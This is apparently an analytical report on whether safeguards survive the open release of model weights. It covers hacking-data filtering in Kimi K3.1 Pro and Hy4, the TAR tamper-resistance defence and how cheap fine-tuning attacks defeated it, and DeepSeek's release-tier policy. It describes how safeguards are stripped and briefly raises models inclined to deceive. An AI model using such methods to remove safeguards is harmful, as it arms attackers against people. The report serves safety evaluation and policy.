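The assessment of Kimi K3 did not stop its release either. TechInformed reported that Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence. The company could reasonably have taken the results as support for its plan, since they placed the model well behind the strongest American ones. They also placed it ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model at hacking a month earlier.

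The researchers also had to decide what to release. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models and code, which other scientists could use to study the defence, but withheld the text they had filtered out. In 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, who had found that fine-tuning could undo their filter for less than $80, withheld the models, the removed data and the fine-tuning code.

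## Leaving dangerous material out of training before an open release

Within four weeks in the autumn of 2026, three leading Chinese developers each announced that they had kept material about hacking out of the training of their new flagship model. Moonshot AI and Tencent then published their models' weights, while Alibaba kept its model closed.

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the dangerous knowledge, and a downloader can get at it by removing the refusals. If the model never learned the material, the downloader has to teach the model that material, which usually takes more data, skill and money.

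### From data selection to release

A large model learns in several stages, and a dangerous ability can come from any of them. In pretraining it trains on trillions of fragments of general text, and in mid-training on a smaller, selected collection, often rich in code or science. In reinforcement learning it attempts tasks in what developers call an environment, which is a set of tasks together with the simulated computer it runs on, and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. If a developer filters only the text, those tasks remain in the training. This matters a lot for hacking, which depends on skill at least as much as on facts.

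The developer first decides which subjects to leave out and where to draw the line between them and harmless material. It then searches the data for every training stage, removes that material, and trains the model on the rest. Comparing this model with an otherwise similar one trained on all the data shows how much the omission reduced the dangerous ability. To find out how hard it would be for a downloader to restore the ability, the developer can train the filtered model further on the missing subject. If the ability is low and hard to restore, the omission is a reason to release the model. If restoring it is easy, the developer should judge the model as if it already had the ability.

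### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October. According to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it is a version of Kimi K3 that received much more training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical command-line work, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

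*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the ability of Moonshot's model to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as its training grew. Moonshot traced the increase to security content mixed into the general mid-training data and to security tasks among the reinforcement-learning environments. It removed both for the open-weight release and kept the general coding tasks.

It then measured the effect on an internal test that uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to make the program run code that the model supplies, despite the usual protections. A version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%.

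Developers rarely publish such a comparison, and this one shows a small effect. The share of unsolved tasks doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker can make up for much of that by trying more often. Suppose every task is equally hard and a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p. The chance of solving a task within three attempts is then

1 − (1 − p)³,

which gives a p of about 54% for the unfiltered version and 43% for the released one. With four attempts per task, the released version would solve 89%, and with five it would solve 94%. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less than this.

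The released model also remained better at this test than Kimi K3, which CAISI had judged capable of attacking small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had initial access. The omissions only slowed the growth of the model's hacking ability. They could hardly have done more, because filtering later training stages only keeps out what those stages would have added, and K3.1 Pro started out as K3, with whatever K3 had already learned about security.

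Moonshot explained in the Reuters report *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) that it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

The company promised the weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the next day that they were on Hugging Face. Maier's detailed account of Moonshot's security work doesn't mention any attempt to restore the ability by further training. Such a test would matter less here than for most filtered models, because anyone who downloads the model gets the 81% without changing it. Training the model to be as good at hacking as possible, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss, would have been more useful because it would have shown how far above 81%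 an attacker could get.

### Hy4

Tencent announced Hy4 on 4 November. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reports that the company limited the model's security training to defensive content. The material it filtered out included exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a flaw), reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). The model still learned to find flaws and help fix them, according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026).

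InternetUA reports that Tencent's security specialists tested Hy4 before the launch and found no sign of an increased risk that people would use it to hack programs or get around protections. They also concluded that it could not make harmful biological experiments substantially easier. How reassuring these findings are depends on which models Tencent compared it with.

At launch, Tencent (2026) promised to publish the weights and system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests, "in the coming days". It published both sixteen days later, on 20 November; TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) reported the release of the weights. 凤凰网's *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026) reports that the card covers Tencent's evaluation methods, the results and the known risks. The article doesn't mention a test of whether further training would bring back what Tencent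 had left out of training.

Tencent also published Hy4's base model, which is the model after pretraining but before training to follow instructions. A base model usually hasn't been trained to refuse requests, so data filtering is close to its only built-in safeguard. If the filtering was weak, a downloader doesn't need to remove any safeguards to get dangerous information from the model.

### Qwen4-Max

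Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion weights, on 16 November. EFE (2026) reports that the company removed training data to limit the model's use in cyberattacks while keeping its defensive functions. But Alibaba kept the weights closed, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships (Stan, 2026).

观察者网 describes Alibaba's and Tencent's measures as ways to reduce the risk of publishing weights. That description fits Tencent better, because Alibaba hasn't published any weights that outsiders could fine-tune to test how long the omission lasts. Alibaba can also protect Qwen4-Max with filters and account bans. The omission could still help if somebody gets past those filters or steals the weights, or if Alibaba uses the same filtered data for a smaller open model later. Alibaba may have kept the weights closed for commercial reasons, so the decision doesn't show that it considered the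 omission inadequate.

### Earlier exclusions in biology

Developers of open models had tried this in biology first. Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences that the Arc Institute and its partners published in February 2025, was trained on genomes from many kinds of organism. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, so that the model would be of little use for designing viruses that infect people. Evo 2 was poor at predicting the genomes of the excluded viruses, but researchers later restored part of this ability by fine-tuning it on viral sequences.

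OpenAI's filter on biological material in gpt-oss had no clear effect, so an attacker had little to restore, whereas the models in *Deep Ignorance* started with a large gap in their knowledge. Kimi K3.1 Pro is closer to gpt-oss because, although its filter had a measurable effect, at release the model still had most of the ability that the filter was meant to remove.

### Whether coding skill carries over to attacks

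Finding a software flaw in order to fix it takes much of the same knowledge as attacking it. A model may therefore get better at attacks just by getting better at code, no matter what material its developer removes from training. Moonshot's result is consistent with this, since K3.1 Pro improved on K3 even without the security data. The result doesn't prove it, because some of the ability may come from security text in K3's pretraining data.

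Kimi K3 itself is possible evidence that a model can be strong in one of the two skills and weak in the other. In July it did well on general tests but scored only 32% on ExploitBench, a set of flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Forkast. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests an explanation. A US official has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the answers of an Anthropic model, and Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. If the accusation is true, K3's training data would have included many examples of good programming and few of attacks.

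If the accusation is true, K3 was an accidental and fairly successful experiment in data filtering. But the accusation is unproven, and a model can be weak at exploits for other reasons. The effect also didn't last. Three months later, K3.1 Pro beat K3 at writing exploits, even though Moonshot had deliberately filtered its training data.

### What defenders lose

Tencent filtered out material on penetration testing and reverse engineering, which defenders use routinely. Companies pay people to attack their networks before criminals do, and analysts take malicious programs apart to learn what they did. A model trained without this material won't refuse to help with such work, but it may do it badly, and the user may not notice.

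Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, has cited Hugging Face's use of an open Chinese model to investigate a break-in at the company. Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026) reports that he argues for a mixture of open and closed models, partly so that more people can use AI for defence. He also urges the whole industry to be careful, since Chinese models are not far behind American ones. His example is a good argument for open weights, but it also counts against filtering too much out of the training data, because a model has to know what an attack looks like to recognise its traces.

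According to Techkoll's summary of this debate, attack and defence are harder to separate in biology than in cybersecurity. Thinking Machines is more hopeful about filtering in fields where the danger depends on specialised knowledge. Both views can be right. Filtering out facts about a virus may hinder vaccine researchers as well as weapons makers, but most other users don't need those facts, whereas almost everyone who writes software needs a model that can find bugs.

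Moonshot responds to the concern about defenders by arguing that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review, and that such abilities should spread gradually. Its filter probably preserved most of this benefit, but only because it also preserved most of the hacking ability. To show that it had avoided the trade-off, a developer would need to report that scores on attack tasks fell much more than scores on finding and fixing flaws. Moonshot's test can't show this, because each task requires the model both to understand a flaw and to exploit it. Tencent and Alibaba could support their claims to have kept defensive abilities by publishing both kinds of score, with and without the filter.

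### Supplying what is missing

The cost of supplying the missing material depends mainly on the subject. Good training text on biological threats is expensive, but material on hacking is easier to get. Security researchers routinely publish explanations of software flaws so that others can learn from them and patch their systems, and people take courses in penetration testing. In this respect, a filter on hacking material resembles the filters on protein models, which cost less than $80 to undo because the missing data was public.

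Tencent says it trained Hy4 on defensive security data, with priority for proof-of-concept work. A proof of concept is code that demonstrates that a flaw is real, and it can be an early step towards a working attack. Someone who wanted to restore Hy4's offensive skills would therefore have some relevant skills in the model to build on.

Hy4 has 770 billion weights and K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion, so fine-tuning either takes far more hardware than a hobbyist owns. Their size gives some protection until a better-equipped group fine-tunes them and shares the result. This protection doesn't come from filtering the training data, so a developer that released a smaller model trained on the same filtered data would lose it.

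### Checking a developer's account

Outsiders can't see what a developer left out of its training data. Moonshot's unfiltered version is private, so nobody else can repeat the comparison that produced the 90.5% and 81.0% figures. Maier makes a similar complaint about the claim that K3.1 Pro trails older closed models, because that claim depends on an internal benchmark.

Once the weights are public, though, anyone with enough hardware can measure what the model can do and how much further training improves it. These measurements matter most for judging the risk, and they don't require access to the training data. Tencent's base model is useful for this because testers can examine its knowledge without refusals getting in the way. It's harder to tell from outside why a model does badly at a dangerous task. The developer may have filtered its data well, trained the model not to show its ability,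 or built a model that is bad at the task. From the low score alone, a tester can't tell how long it would stay low under fine-tuning.

All of these checks come too late to prevent a bad release. Before release, a developer could let an outside institute test the filtered and unfiltered versions of the model and inspect a sample of the removed material. Publishing all of that material would make the developer's claim easier to check, but it would also give attackers a dataset for undoing the filter.

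### Omission as a condition of release

There are good reasons to require developers to leave dangerous material out of open models' training data. Missing knowledge is the only built-in safeguard that can still protect people after someone has removed a model's refusals, and filtering takes little extra computing power. Developers also have to filter before or during training, so a requirement they know about in advance would change what they build. China's draft export controls, which would restrict some AI tools for finding software flaws, may also push its developers towards leaving out dangerous material.

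But a developer can meet such a rule and still publish a dangerous model. Moonshot removed security data at two stages, and the resulting model could still exploit four out of five of the flaws in its test. A better rule would limit how much dangerous ability a model has after a serious attempt to restore that ability, and let the developer decide how much filtering is needed to meet the limit.

Moonshot's own principle has the advantage of concerning ability, and it is specific enough for outsiders to hold the company to it. But it sets the limit at the abilities of the best closed models, which most attackers can't use freely, so a model can stay within the limit and still give criminals much more ability than they had. The limit also rises every time a closed developer releases a stronger model, whether or not anyone's defences have improved.

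Comparing K3.1 Pro with other downloadable models would better show what its release added. GLM-5.3 is the obvious choice because it had been public since the summer. If GLM-5.3 does as well as K3.1 Pro on the same tasks, the new release added little risk and Moonshot's filter made little difference. If K3.1 Pro does much better, the 9.5 points that Moonshot removed are small compared with what the release gave attackers.

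## How weak tamper resistance can mislead a release decision

Two ways to make a safeguard last are to leave dangerous material out of training and to train a finished model to resist later tampering. Developers who use either method have to decide how far to trust it, and they can get this badly wrong even if nobody misleads them on purpose.

Researchers may test a defence against attacks that are each limited to a certain amount of fine-tuning, and find that it holds against most of them. Someone then summarises the result by calling the model tamper-resistant, without mentioning the limit or the few attacks that succeeded. A manager deciding whether to approve a release may take "tamper-resistant" to mean that people won't be able to remove the safeguard, and so judge the model by how it behaves with the safeguard in place. The researchers' result may be accurate, but it applies only to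 attacks within the fine-tuning limit, which people who download the model can exceed.

### The claims for TAR

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) is a useful case because other researchers checked its claims in detail and its creators then revised them. It was a research project that its creators didn't use to justify releasing a dangerous model. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) wanted to prevent fine-tuning from restoring a model's dangerous knowledge, while keeping its ordinary skills intact. They first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, to scramble its internal processing of text about a dangerous subject. They then ran many short practice attacks on the model, each up to 64 fine-tuning steps long, and adjusted its weights to make such attacks less effective.

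On a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, where random guessing scores 25%, the original model scored 70.5% and the TAR model 28.1%. After 26 fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, while the best other defence in the comparison averaged 61.3%.

Tamirisa and colleagues connected this result to release decisions. They described a need for new approaches to "enabling the safe release of open-weight LLMs", and suggested that progress would give regulators and developers a valuable tool. They also warned that developers might be breaching their legal duty of reasonable care if their models are easy to turn to harmful use. A developer that wanted to publish a model could easily have concluded that the paper offered a way to make the release safe.

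The paper is more cautious in its limitations section, which acknowledges that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance and recommends it only as a supplement to other ways of keeping defenders ahead. A reader who saw only the abstract would miss this.

### From thousands of steps to hundreds

The claim about TAR's resistance became much weaker within a year. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2024 version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps in tests with 28 attacks. The version published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, claimed resistance to "hundreds of steps" and reported 26 attacks, which used 500 steps by default (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025).

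The TAR team released its code and models on 7 August 2024. On 14 October it announced in its public code repository, *tamper-resistance* (2024), that it had found contamination in its training data. The data meant to preserve the model's ordinary skills contained a lot of the material that the model was supposed to lose. Without any tampering, Qi and colleagues got this first model to answer more than 45% of the biology questions correctly by changing only the format of the questions. The TAR team trained a second model on cleaned data, and the weakness disappeared.

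The other problem, which led to the smaller claim, involved the order in which fine-tuning presents training examples, which is normally random. In December 2024, Qi and colleagues reported that TAR's resistance to 1,000-step attacks depended heavily on this order. The TAR team confirmed the finding and traced the problem to a software library that had overridden its settings, so the original tests had used only orders already used in training the model to resist attacks. After the fix, the defence held fairly steadily for 500 steps and became unpredictable between 500 and 1,000.

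The team deserves credit for publishing the notice, explaining the fault and reducing its claim. But anyone who had relied on the first version would have overestimated the number of steps tenfold, and a developer that had already released a model on that basis couldn't have withdrawn it.

Even the original figure of 5,000 steps represents little computing. Qi and colleagues estimate that a 1,000-step attack on TAR takes roughly 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, which a current data-centre chip can do in about an hour for perhaps $5. A 5,000-step attack would therefore cost about $25 in computing, and a 500-step attack about $2.50. Neither cost would deter an attacker who already had suitable training data.

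### What the re-evaluation found

Qi and colleagues at Princeton University and Google tested two defences, TAR and RepNoise, using the models their creators had published. RepNoise tries to turn a model's internal representation of harmful material into random noise. Its creators had reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

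The team first repeated the original tests with the original code, running each attack five times with the training examples in a different order each time. For TAR, it repeated three attacks on the second model. The TAR paper had reported that two failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. Those figures were within the range of the new results, but for each attack at least one of the five runs exceeded 60%. For RepNoise, in two of the three settings tested, at least one run left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one.

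This variation matters because an attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of working each time. A researcher who runs it once will probably report that the defence held. An attacker who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success.

Small changes to the attacks made them succeed more reliably and barely affected the resources they needed. Both defences also lost much of their effect when the team fine-tuned the models on text without any of the dangerous material. The models could not have learned the missing knowledge from that text, so the defences had mostly hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

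About three-quarters of the questions used to test the RepNoise defence also appeared in its training data, so the original result gave little information about how the model would handle new questions.

TAR also damaged the model more than its creators' main test of general knowledge had suggested. Qi and colleagues compared the second TAR model with the original on a wider set of tests:

| Test | Original model | With TAR |
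|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Programming | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI test) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

The model often answered harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", with nonsense. It also became more willing to answer harmful requests outside the subject TAR was meant to protect. A developer that checked only that subject would have missed this and thought the model safer.

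### An average can hide the attack that works

The TAR paper's main table gives the average result over all attacks. This is a reasonable way to compare research methods, but an attacker won't choose an attack at random. In the 2025 version, a chart shows the result of each of the 26 attacks on the biology model. Most left its accuracy near 25%, but six raised it above 50%, and the most effective reached 68%, almost as high as the original model's 70.5%. Someone who saw only the 35.2% average could conclude that the model had recovered little of its knowledge, when an attacker could recover nearly all of it.

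The average also depends on which attacks the researchers include. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 attacks in the earlier version were variations of fine-tuning on the same dataset. Only two belonged to a type that both teams found could defeat TAR. If two attacks restore accuracy to 70% and the other 26 leave it at 25%, the average is about 28%. Adding more attacks that are known to fail would bring the average closer to 25% without making the model safer.

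The TAR team looked for weaknesses and fixed them. When it added one successful type of attack to the model's training, the accuracy that this type could restore fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. This is a good way to improve a defence before release, but the final score then partly measures how well the defence handles attacks its creators already knew about, and an attacker may use one that was unknown to them.

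More recent evidence also suggests that defences of this kind are weak. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, one of them TAR. They could make every model give harmful answers while it kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, reports that safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning remained weak against kinds of tampering that need fewer resources.

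### What a passed test is worth

A test can be fairly good and still give a developer false assurance if most of the defences that researchers propose are weak. Suppose that 10% of proposed defences are durable. Durable ones pass a test 95% of the time, and fragile ones pass 40% of the time because the test misses the attacks that would break them. All these numbers are invented. Out of 1,000 proposed defences, the results would be:

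| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durable | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Fragile | 360 | 540 | 900 |
| Total | 455 | 545 | 1,000 |

Of the 455 that pass, only 95 are durable, so the chance that a defence is durable given that it passed is

0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.40) ≈ 21%.

Passing the test raises the developer's confidence that the defence is durable from 10% to 21%, so the defence is still probably fragile. A failure is much more informative, because only 5 of the 545 defences that fail, or about 1%, are durable.

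Now suppose that releasing the model does 1 unit of harm if the safeguard holds and 10 if it doesn't. A developer that takes the pass as proof expects 1 unit of harm. It should expect

0.21 × 1 + 0.79 × 10 ≈ 8.1 units.

If the release also does 5 units of good, the developer will expect a net benefit of 4 units, but on average the release will do about 3 units of net harm.

In this example, the developer would have been better off without the safeguard. It would have expected a release to cause 10 units of harm and 5 of good, and would have kept the weights private. The safeguard lowers the expected harm of a release to about 8 units, but it also makes the developer overconfident enough to release the weights.

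The release is worthwhile only if the chance that the safeguard is durable exceeds about 56%. More testing could establish this. If each test were independent and had the same error rates, passing a second test would raise the chance to about 39%, and passing a third would raise it to about 60%. But two tests that use the same attacks tend to miss the same weaknesses, so passing a second may barely raise the chance unless an independent team designs new attacks tailored to the safeguard.

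A stricter test also helps. If only 1% of fragile defences could pass, a defence that passed once would have a 91% chance of being durable. A pass is weaker evidence if researchers keep adjusting a defence until it passes a fixed set of attacks. If this lets 80% of fragile defences pass, a pass raises the chance of durability only from 10% to 12%.

Nobody knows what share of defences are durable. The 10% figure could be too low for data filtering, since the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood far more fine-tuning than earlier defences had. For defences added after training, 10% may be too high, judging by the record so far. A developer should therefore start with a low estimate of the chance that a new defence of this kind is durable, even if the paper describing it looks careful.

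### When a weak safeguard deserves partial credit

A safeguard can be worth having even if it doesn't stop everyone. Many people who would misuse a model won't spend an evening learning how to fine-tune it. Qi and colleagues accept that the defences they tested may make attacks harder for some attackers, and that protection against accidental removal would be useful progress.

This reply is right, but how much it supports a release depends on who would do the harm. Imagine two models, each of which would do 10 units of harm without a safeguard. One is mainly useful for petty fraud, and most of the harm comes from large numbers of casual users. The other could help with a biological attack, and nearly all the harm comes from the few groups capable of carrying one out. The same weak safeguard stops half of the casual misuse and none of the skilled misuse:

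| | Casual misuse | Skilled misuse | Total without safeguard | Total with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud model | 8 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Biological model | 0.5 | 9.5 | 10 | 9.75 |

If each release does 7 units of good, the safeguard is enough to justify publishing the fraud model, but it barely changes the case for publishing the biological one. It is therefore reasonable to give a weak safeguard partial credit when harm grows with the number of people who misuse a model, and society could tolerate the harm from those who might get past the safeguard. This isn't reasonable when one success by a skilled group would be a catastrophe, because the safeguard is unlikely to stop that group.

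The credit also has to shrink over time. If the harm in the example occurs evenly over a year and after four months somebody shares a copy of the fraud model without its safeguard, the safeguard prevents only a third of the harm the developer expected it to prevent. The total harm is then about 8.7 units, and the release is no longer worthwhile. Before deciding how much credit to give, a developer should estimate how soon such a copy will be shared, which may be within days for a popular model.

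Falling computing costs have a similar effect. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, calculates how much the computing needed to remove a safeguard must cost today for that cost to stay above $10,000 for three years. If only hardware improves, at 1.4 times a year, the figure is about $27,000. If better algorithms bring the total improvement to 4.2 times a year, it is about $700,000. The higher figure is uncertain because algorithms improve unevenly, but both are far above what attackers have needed to spend on computing to overcome the defences tested so far.

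The post also identifies a limit on how much protection any safeguard can provide. Once training a similar model from scratch is cheaper than removing the safeguard, attackers can train their own instead, so a developer should give no extra credit for making the safeguard stronger. Small, specialised models could reach this point within a few years, but the largest language models are still a long way from it.

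Anyone crediting a safeguard for partial protection should also consider how it harms legitimate users. A safeguard that deters some casual misuse but makes the model fail at school mathematics isn't worth having. Tamirisa and colleagues mention another possible drawback. When TAR blocks an attack, it also leaves the model much worse at everything else. That is fine if the user is an attacker, but a biologist whose training data happens to include some of the restricted material could ruin the model by accident.

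A developer that gives a safeguard partial credit should say how much harm it expects the safeguard to prevent, among which users and for how long. If it can't, it should evaluate the model as though the safeguard weren't there. It can still include the safeguard, since even an unmeasured defence may do some good if it has few side effects.

### What a durability claim should state

In the conference abstract of *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi and colleagues caution against "over-reliance" on these safeguards "in their current state". They point to security ratings for safes as a model for honest claims. A TL-15 rating, for example, means that a safe can resist an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

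Their paper includes a checklist for researchers. It recommends repeating each attack with different random settings and reporting the worst result, using well-tested attack software, and either covering every attack within the stated limits or narrowing the claim. It also recommends looking for side effects and being careful about claims that a model has "unlearned" something. A developer deciding on a release needs some further information, such as what the model can do once the safeguard fails. An honest claim should therefore state:

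1. The exact model and version that the researchers tested, and the dangerous ability that the safeguard is supposed to block. A result for a model with 8 billion weights may not apply to one with 800 billion.
2. The full attack budget, and the kinds of tampering that the tests left out.
3. The worst result as well as the average, with the number of times the researchers ran each attack.
4. Who carried out the attacks, whether they designed them for this particular defence, and whether they were independent of the people who built it.
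5. What the model can do after the most successful attack, compared with the same model without the defence and with other models that people can already download.
6. How the defence affects the model's ordinary abilities and its other safeguards.
7. The date of the tests, since people may develop better attacks later, and any known failures or corrections since then.

The compute cost of the most successful attack should be stated in dollars as well as training steps, because most people who approve releases can't judge whether 5,000 steps is a lot. The cost of obtaining the data should be listed separately.

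TAR's creators published tests of the defence on one 8-billion-weight model, using 26 fine-tuning attacks that ran for 500 steps by default. The attacks raised the model's accuracy on a set of biology questions from 28% to an average of 35%, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model. The most effective attack raised it to 68%. An independent team exceeded 60% with attacks that the creators had originally reported as failures or partial successes, at a computing cost of a few dollars. The defence also reduced the model's score on school mathematics from 74% to 5%.

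Someone deciding whether to publish a dangerous model could read that paragraph in under a minute and would know not to rely on the safeguard.

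## What developers say about safeguards removed after release

Most developers accept that they lose control of a model once they publish its weights. In response, some test the model in the form a downloader could run, some write limits into the licence, and some argue that defenders with good models will keep up with attackers. In December 2026, DeepSeek went further and wrote down the conditions under which it would keep weights private.

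### DeepSeek's separate decisions on hosting and weights

DeepSeek's policy summary describes separate assessments for hosting a model and publishing its weights. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* reports that each also has its own approval. A model that DeepSeek clears for its own servers therefore doesn't automatically qualify for download.

The Chinese technology site 智东西 gives the fullest account of the assessment. DeepSeek asks what dangerous abilities the model has, whether the model tends to use them, and whether the safeguards available in a given release channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The last answer can differ between channels for the same model. For example, a filter on DeepSeek's servers that blocks malware requests counts in favour of hosting the model but not of publishing its weights.

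DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight models and with leading closed models that people can use through an API. It does this separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, because a model with mediocre scores overall could still lead in one of these areas. The comparison puts the model in one of three tiers:

| Tier | Level in a risk area | Conditions for publishing weights |
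|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis, strict mitigation, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

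A model that reaches L3 in even one area must meet the strictest conditions. The tests without service-layer guardrails apply to every model DeepSeek plans to publish, whatever its tier, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek would not accept. The company takes its red lines from a risk management framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. 观察者网 reports that there are five red lines, and that they take into account where a model operates, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. At L3, the risk remaining after mitigation must stay below the red line by a margin that DeepSeek records internally.

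Outsiders may never see how wide that margin is, because DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish the full analysis. It does promise to state in each model card that it has carried out the assessment, and to summarise the results and its reasons for release. Readers could then check which risks DeepSeek considered, but not whether its experts set the margin sensibly.

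If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with the release. It can pause, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee can invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of the teams that release them. This helps protect against pressure to publish on time, but the committee that makes the final decision still includes people whose work depends on releases. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will reliably keep such promises when safety conflicts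 with their commercial interests.

### Tiers that move with the competition

The tiers are relative, so a model's tier can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 on a test of hacking ability and the best closed model scores 70. A new DeepSeek model that scores 72 is in L3. If a competitor then releases a closed model that scores 85, DeepSeek's model drops to L2 and the company no longer has to show a safety margin. If someone else publishes an open-weight model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model drops to L1.

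The drop to L1 is easy to defend because anyone who wants that level of help can already download a better model. The drop to L2 is harder to defend because attackers can't freely use a stronger closed model, so its existence does little to reduce the extra help that DeepSeek's weights would give them.

The policy partly corrects for this. For each hazard, DeepSeek records the likelihood, severity and uncertainty, as well as the release's marginal and cumulative contributions. The cumulative figure should make a series of small increases harder to miss. But neither 智东西 nor 观察者网 mentions a total at which DeepSeek would stop publishing, and without such a limit the figure may have little influence on any single decision.

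### Does a safeguard have to last?

For L2 models, DeepSeek prefers mitigations that remain effective after release. This could mean only that they must be built into the weights, in which case ordinary refusal training is enough, even though a downloader can remove it. It could also mean that they must withstand tampering, which would require something more like data filtering that testers have tried hard to undo.

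Even on the stricter reading, this is a preference, not a condition. DeepSeek could still publish an L2 model whose safeguards wouldn't last, as long as it had considered better ones and the committee approved.

The measures that 智东西 lists don't settle which reading is right. DeepSeek filters its pretraining data and later trains the model on labelled examples to make it safer. For open-weight releases, it publishes a model card and sometimes a technical report, and sets licence and acceptable-use terms. After release, it follows news and research about its models and takes reports from users. This monitoring could help DeepSeek decide about its next model, but it can't repair the copies that people already have.

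观察者网 notes that users can modify a model once its weights are public. Neither its article nor 智东西's longer one describes a commitment to fine-tune a model and test the result. A news summary could easily omit such a detail, so the policy may still include such a test.

A model's tier could depend on whether DeepSeek removes its refusals before testing it. The model in the earlier example scores 5 on a test of dangerous abilities with its refusals and 48 without them, while the best existing open-weight model scores 40 without refusals. If DeepSeek turns off only the service-layer guardrails, the model scores 5 and falls in L1. If DeepSeek also removes the refusals, the model scores 48, falls in L2 and needs the committee's approval. The choice probably matters little for hacking, since DeepSeek's V4-Pro rarely refused the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks, but it could matter a lot for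 biology, where refusals hid most of what gpt-oss could do.

The L3 margin raises the same problem. If the red line were a score of 60, a model that scored 20 with refusals and 72 without them would be well inside the line or beyond it, depending on which score counted. DeepSeek could justify the release only by showing that the refusals would withstand attempts to remove them. That would make durability a condition of release in practice, even if the policy never mentioned it.

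DeepSeek also considers a model's tendencies. 刘 explains that the company distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that is inclined to. This distinction is sensible for accidents, because most people who download a model don't want to make it deceptive. It offers much less protection against deliberate misuse, because fine-tuning can change a model's inclinations far more easily than its abilities.

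### Is the policy still in force?

On 4 December, 观察者网 found that the file was no longer on DeepSeek's website and worked from copies that other people had saved. It gave no reason for the removal. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, published on 5 December, treated the policy as current and didn't mention that the file was missing.

On 6 December, it was unclear whether DeepSeek had dropped the policy, was revising it, or had taken the file down for an unrelated reason. DeepSeek's next open-weight release should offer better evidence, because the policy requires the model card to include a statement about the risk assessment.

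### Meta's return to open weights

Unlike Meta's earlier Llama models, Muse Spark was closed when it launched in April 2026 (Fortune, 2026). eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) reported that Meta then published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August and planned to publish those of a version of Muse Spark within weeks. In an essay quoted by Fortune (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that American open models should be the best in the world, and that this required removing obstacles to their development.

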